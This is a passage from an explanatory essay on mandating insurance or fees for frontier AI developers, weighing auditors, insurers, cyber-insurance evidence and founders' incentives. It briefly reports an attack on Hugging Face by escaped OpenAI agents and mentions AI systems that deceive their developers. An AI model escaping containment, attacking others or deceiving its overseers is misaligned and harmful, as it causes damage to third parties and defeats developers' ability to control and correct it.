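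Governments have also been poor at charging for risk. The American government once charged nuclear operators a fee based only on a plant's power output, which gave operators no reason to run their plants more safely. The September 11 attacks in 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion. Many then stopped selling terrorism cover, and the government agreed to share future losses. It charges insurers a roughly flat rate, and only after an attack.

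Trout would spend the AI fees on safety research, using them to match developers' contributions in a way that favours projects several developers support. Under the usual matching formula, a project that received $1 million from each of four developers would end up with $16 million, while one that received $4 million from a single developer would get no extra money. Developers underfund research that their rivals can copy, and the matching would help correct this.

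### Insurers or auditors

Lawmakers have so far shown more interest in private auditors than in insurers. The federal FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers hire licensed organisations to check their safety work. *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) reports that Connecticut has enacted a pilot scheme with up to five such organisations and that Virginia is studying the idea. A California bill to protect approved developers from lawsuits failed.

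Weil objects that developers would usually choose and pay their own auditors, who would have a reason to be lenient. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks could shop around for a good rating. An insurer, by contrast, has to pay the claims if it wrongly judges a developer to be safe. Weil's historical example is Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on billions of products. Fire insurers backed its founding in 1894 because they needed honest tests of electricity, then a dangerous new technology.

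Weil would therefore make developers carry liability insurance and let insurers do the checking. The government would set the minimum cover and make sure that insurers could pay, without judging which models were safe. But he concedes that premiums would not reflect the most extreme risks, because a large enough disaster would bankrupt the insurer too. The insurer would then have no more reason than an auditor to worry about such a disaster. Weil would make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the extreme risks.

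Weil also argues that many precautions against ordinary accidents, such as better containment and closer monitoring of AI agents, would help prevent catastrophes. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped agents supports this, since better containment could have stopped it and might also stop something far worse. But insurers would give no discount for a precaution that helped only in the very largest disasters.

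The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers would check AI developers very carefully, even when insuring against ordinary accidents. Their paper *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025) describes how the US government hoped in 2012 that insurers would improve computer security by charging well-protected companies lower premiums. Most insurers instead set premiums by a company's revenue and industry, and judged its security with questionnaires that could not show whether it had set up its safeguards properly. Companies that spent more on security often paid the same premium as those that spent less, so insurance gave them little reason to spend more.

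Insurers were also slow to understand the danger. A surge in ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, surprised them in 2019 and 2020, and they doubled or tripled many premiums. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff add that insurers avoided stricter checks for fear of losing customers to competitors. Weil expects the same pressure to corrupt auditors. Some lawyers whom insurers supplied after an attack also discouraged investigators from recording what had gone wrong, in case victims used the records in court.

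Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be even harder because companies have little reason to report failures, the technology changes quickly, and nobody agrees on which safeguards work. They would rather have regulators require tests, audits and accident reports.

Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan customers' systems continuously, and they have agreed to require some safeguards, such as multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also credits insurers' caution with helping to make that safeguard standard. But insurers only had to spread a remedy that was already known, and there is no comparable remedy for an AI system that deceives its developers.

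Trout also argues that crude premiums can help, because a company that pays more as it grows has a reason to grow more slowly. He points out that cyber insurance is profitable. Even in 2017, when the NotPetya attack alone cost insurers $3 billion, they paid out only about a third of what they collected. But these profits are equally consistent with Schwarcz and Wolff's account, since an insurer can make money by charging enough and excluding the worst risks while its customers remain as badly protected as before.

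The lack of past AI catastrophes is a serious problem for insurers, but they may still be able to price the risk. Weil notes that insurers covered satellite launches before any satellite had a loss record, and priced coverage for reactors before one had melted down. But they included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge until September 2001. Trout concludes that insurers can price a danger they know about, even with little data, but fail badly when they haven't thought of it. People have thought about many possible AI disasters, but one could still happen that nobody anticipated.

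On balance, the cyber evidence is a good reason to reject a broad mandate with competing insurers. It is weaker evidence against a specialised insurer with a few very large customers, which is closer to the nuclear case.

As of December 2026, no government appears to have required frontier developers to insure against catastrophe. Weil says the FRONTIER Act would have to be amended to link its audits to insurance. Weil and Arnold (2025) argue in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that a mandate would also depend on the liability law behind it. If a state shielded developers from claims over catastrophes, insurers would have no such claims to pay and so no reason to help prevent catastrophes.

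### Premiums and bunkers

Neither insurance nor a court can take away a leader's bunker, but making a company pay premiums in advance partly offsets the bunker's effect on the leader's incentives. The premium lowers the value of the leader's shares whether or not a catastrophe happens, and a bunker doesn't protect against that loss.

The size of the charge matters, though. A founder with 2 percent of a company would bear about $4 million of a $200 million premium, which a billionaire would hardly notice. The same founder's share of a $16 billion government fee would be $320 million. If the fee were lower for safer systems, even a completely selfish founder with a perfect bunker would have a reason to improve safety.

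| Design | Company insolvency | Misjudged risk | Leaders' private hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-style pool | Helps up to the pool's limit | Helps if insurers inspect and charge for risk | Little effect |
| Trout's narrow mandate | Little help in the largest disasters | Helps if the insurer is independent | An insurer could stop even a hedged leader |
| Friedman's shared liability | Helps up to the industry's total assets | Helps if rivals see the danger and can act | Rivals could press a hedged leader |
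| Catastrophe bonds | Very little help at first | A public price could give a warning | Little effect |
| Government fee | Avoids the problem by charging first | Replaces leaders' estimates with experts' | A large fee would affect even a hedged leader |

An insurer could also make deferred pay a condition of cover by requiring founders to keep most of their shares for ten years. This would not need a new law.
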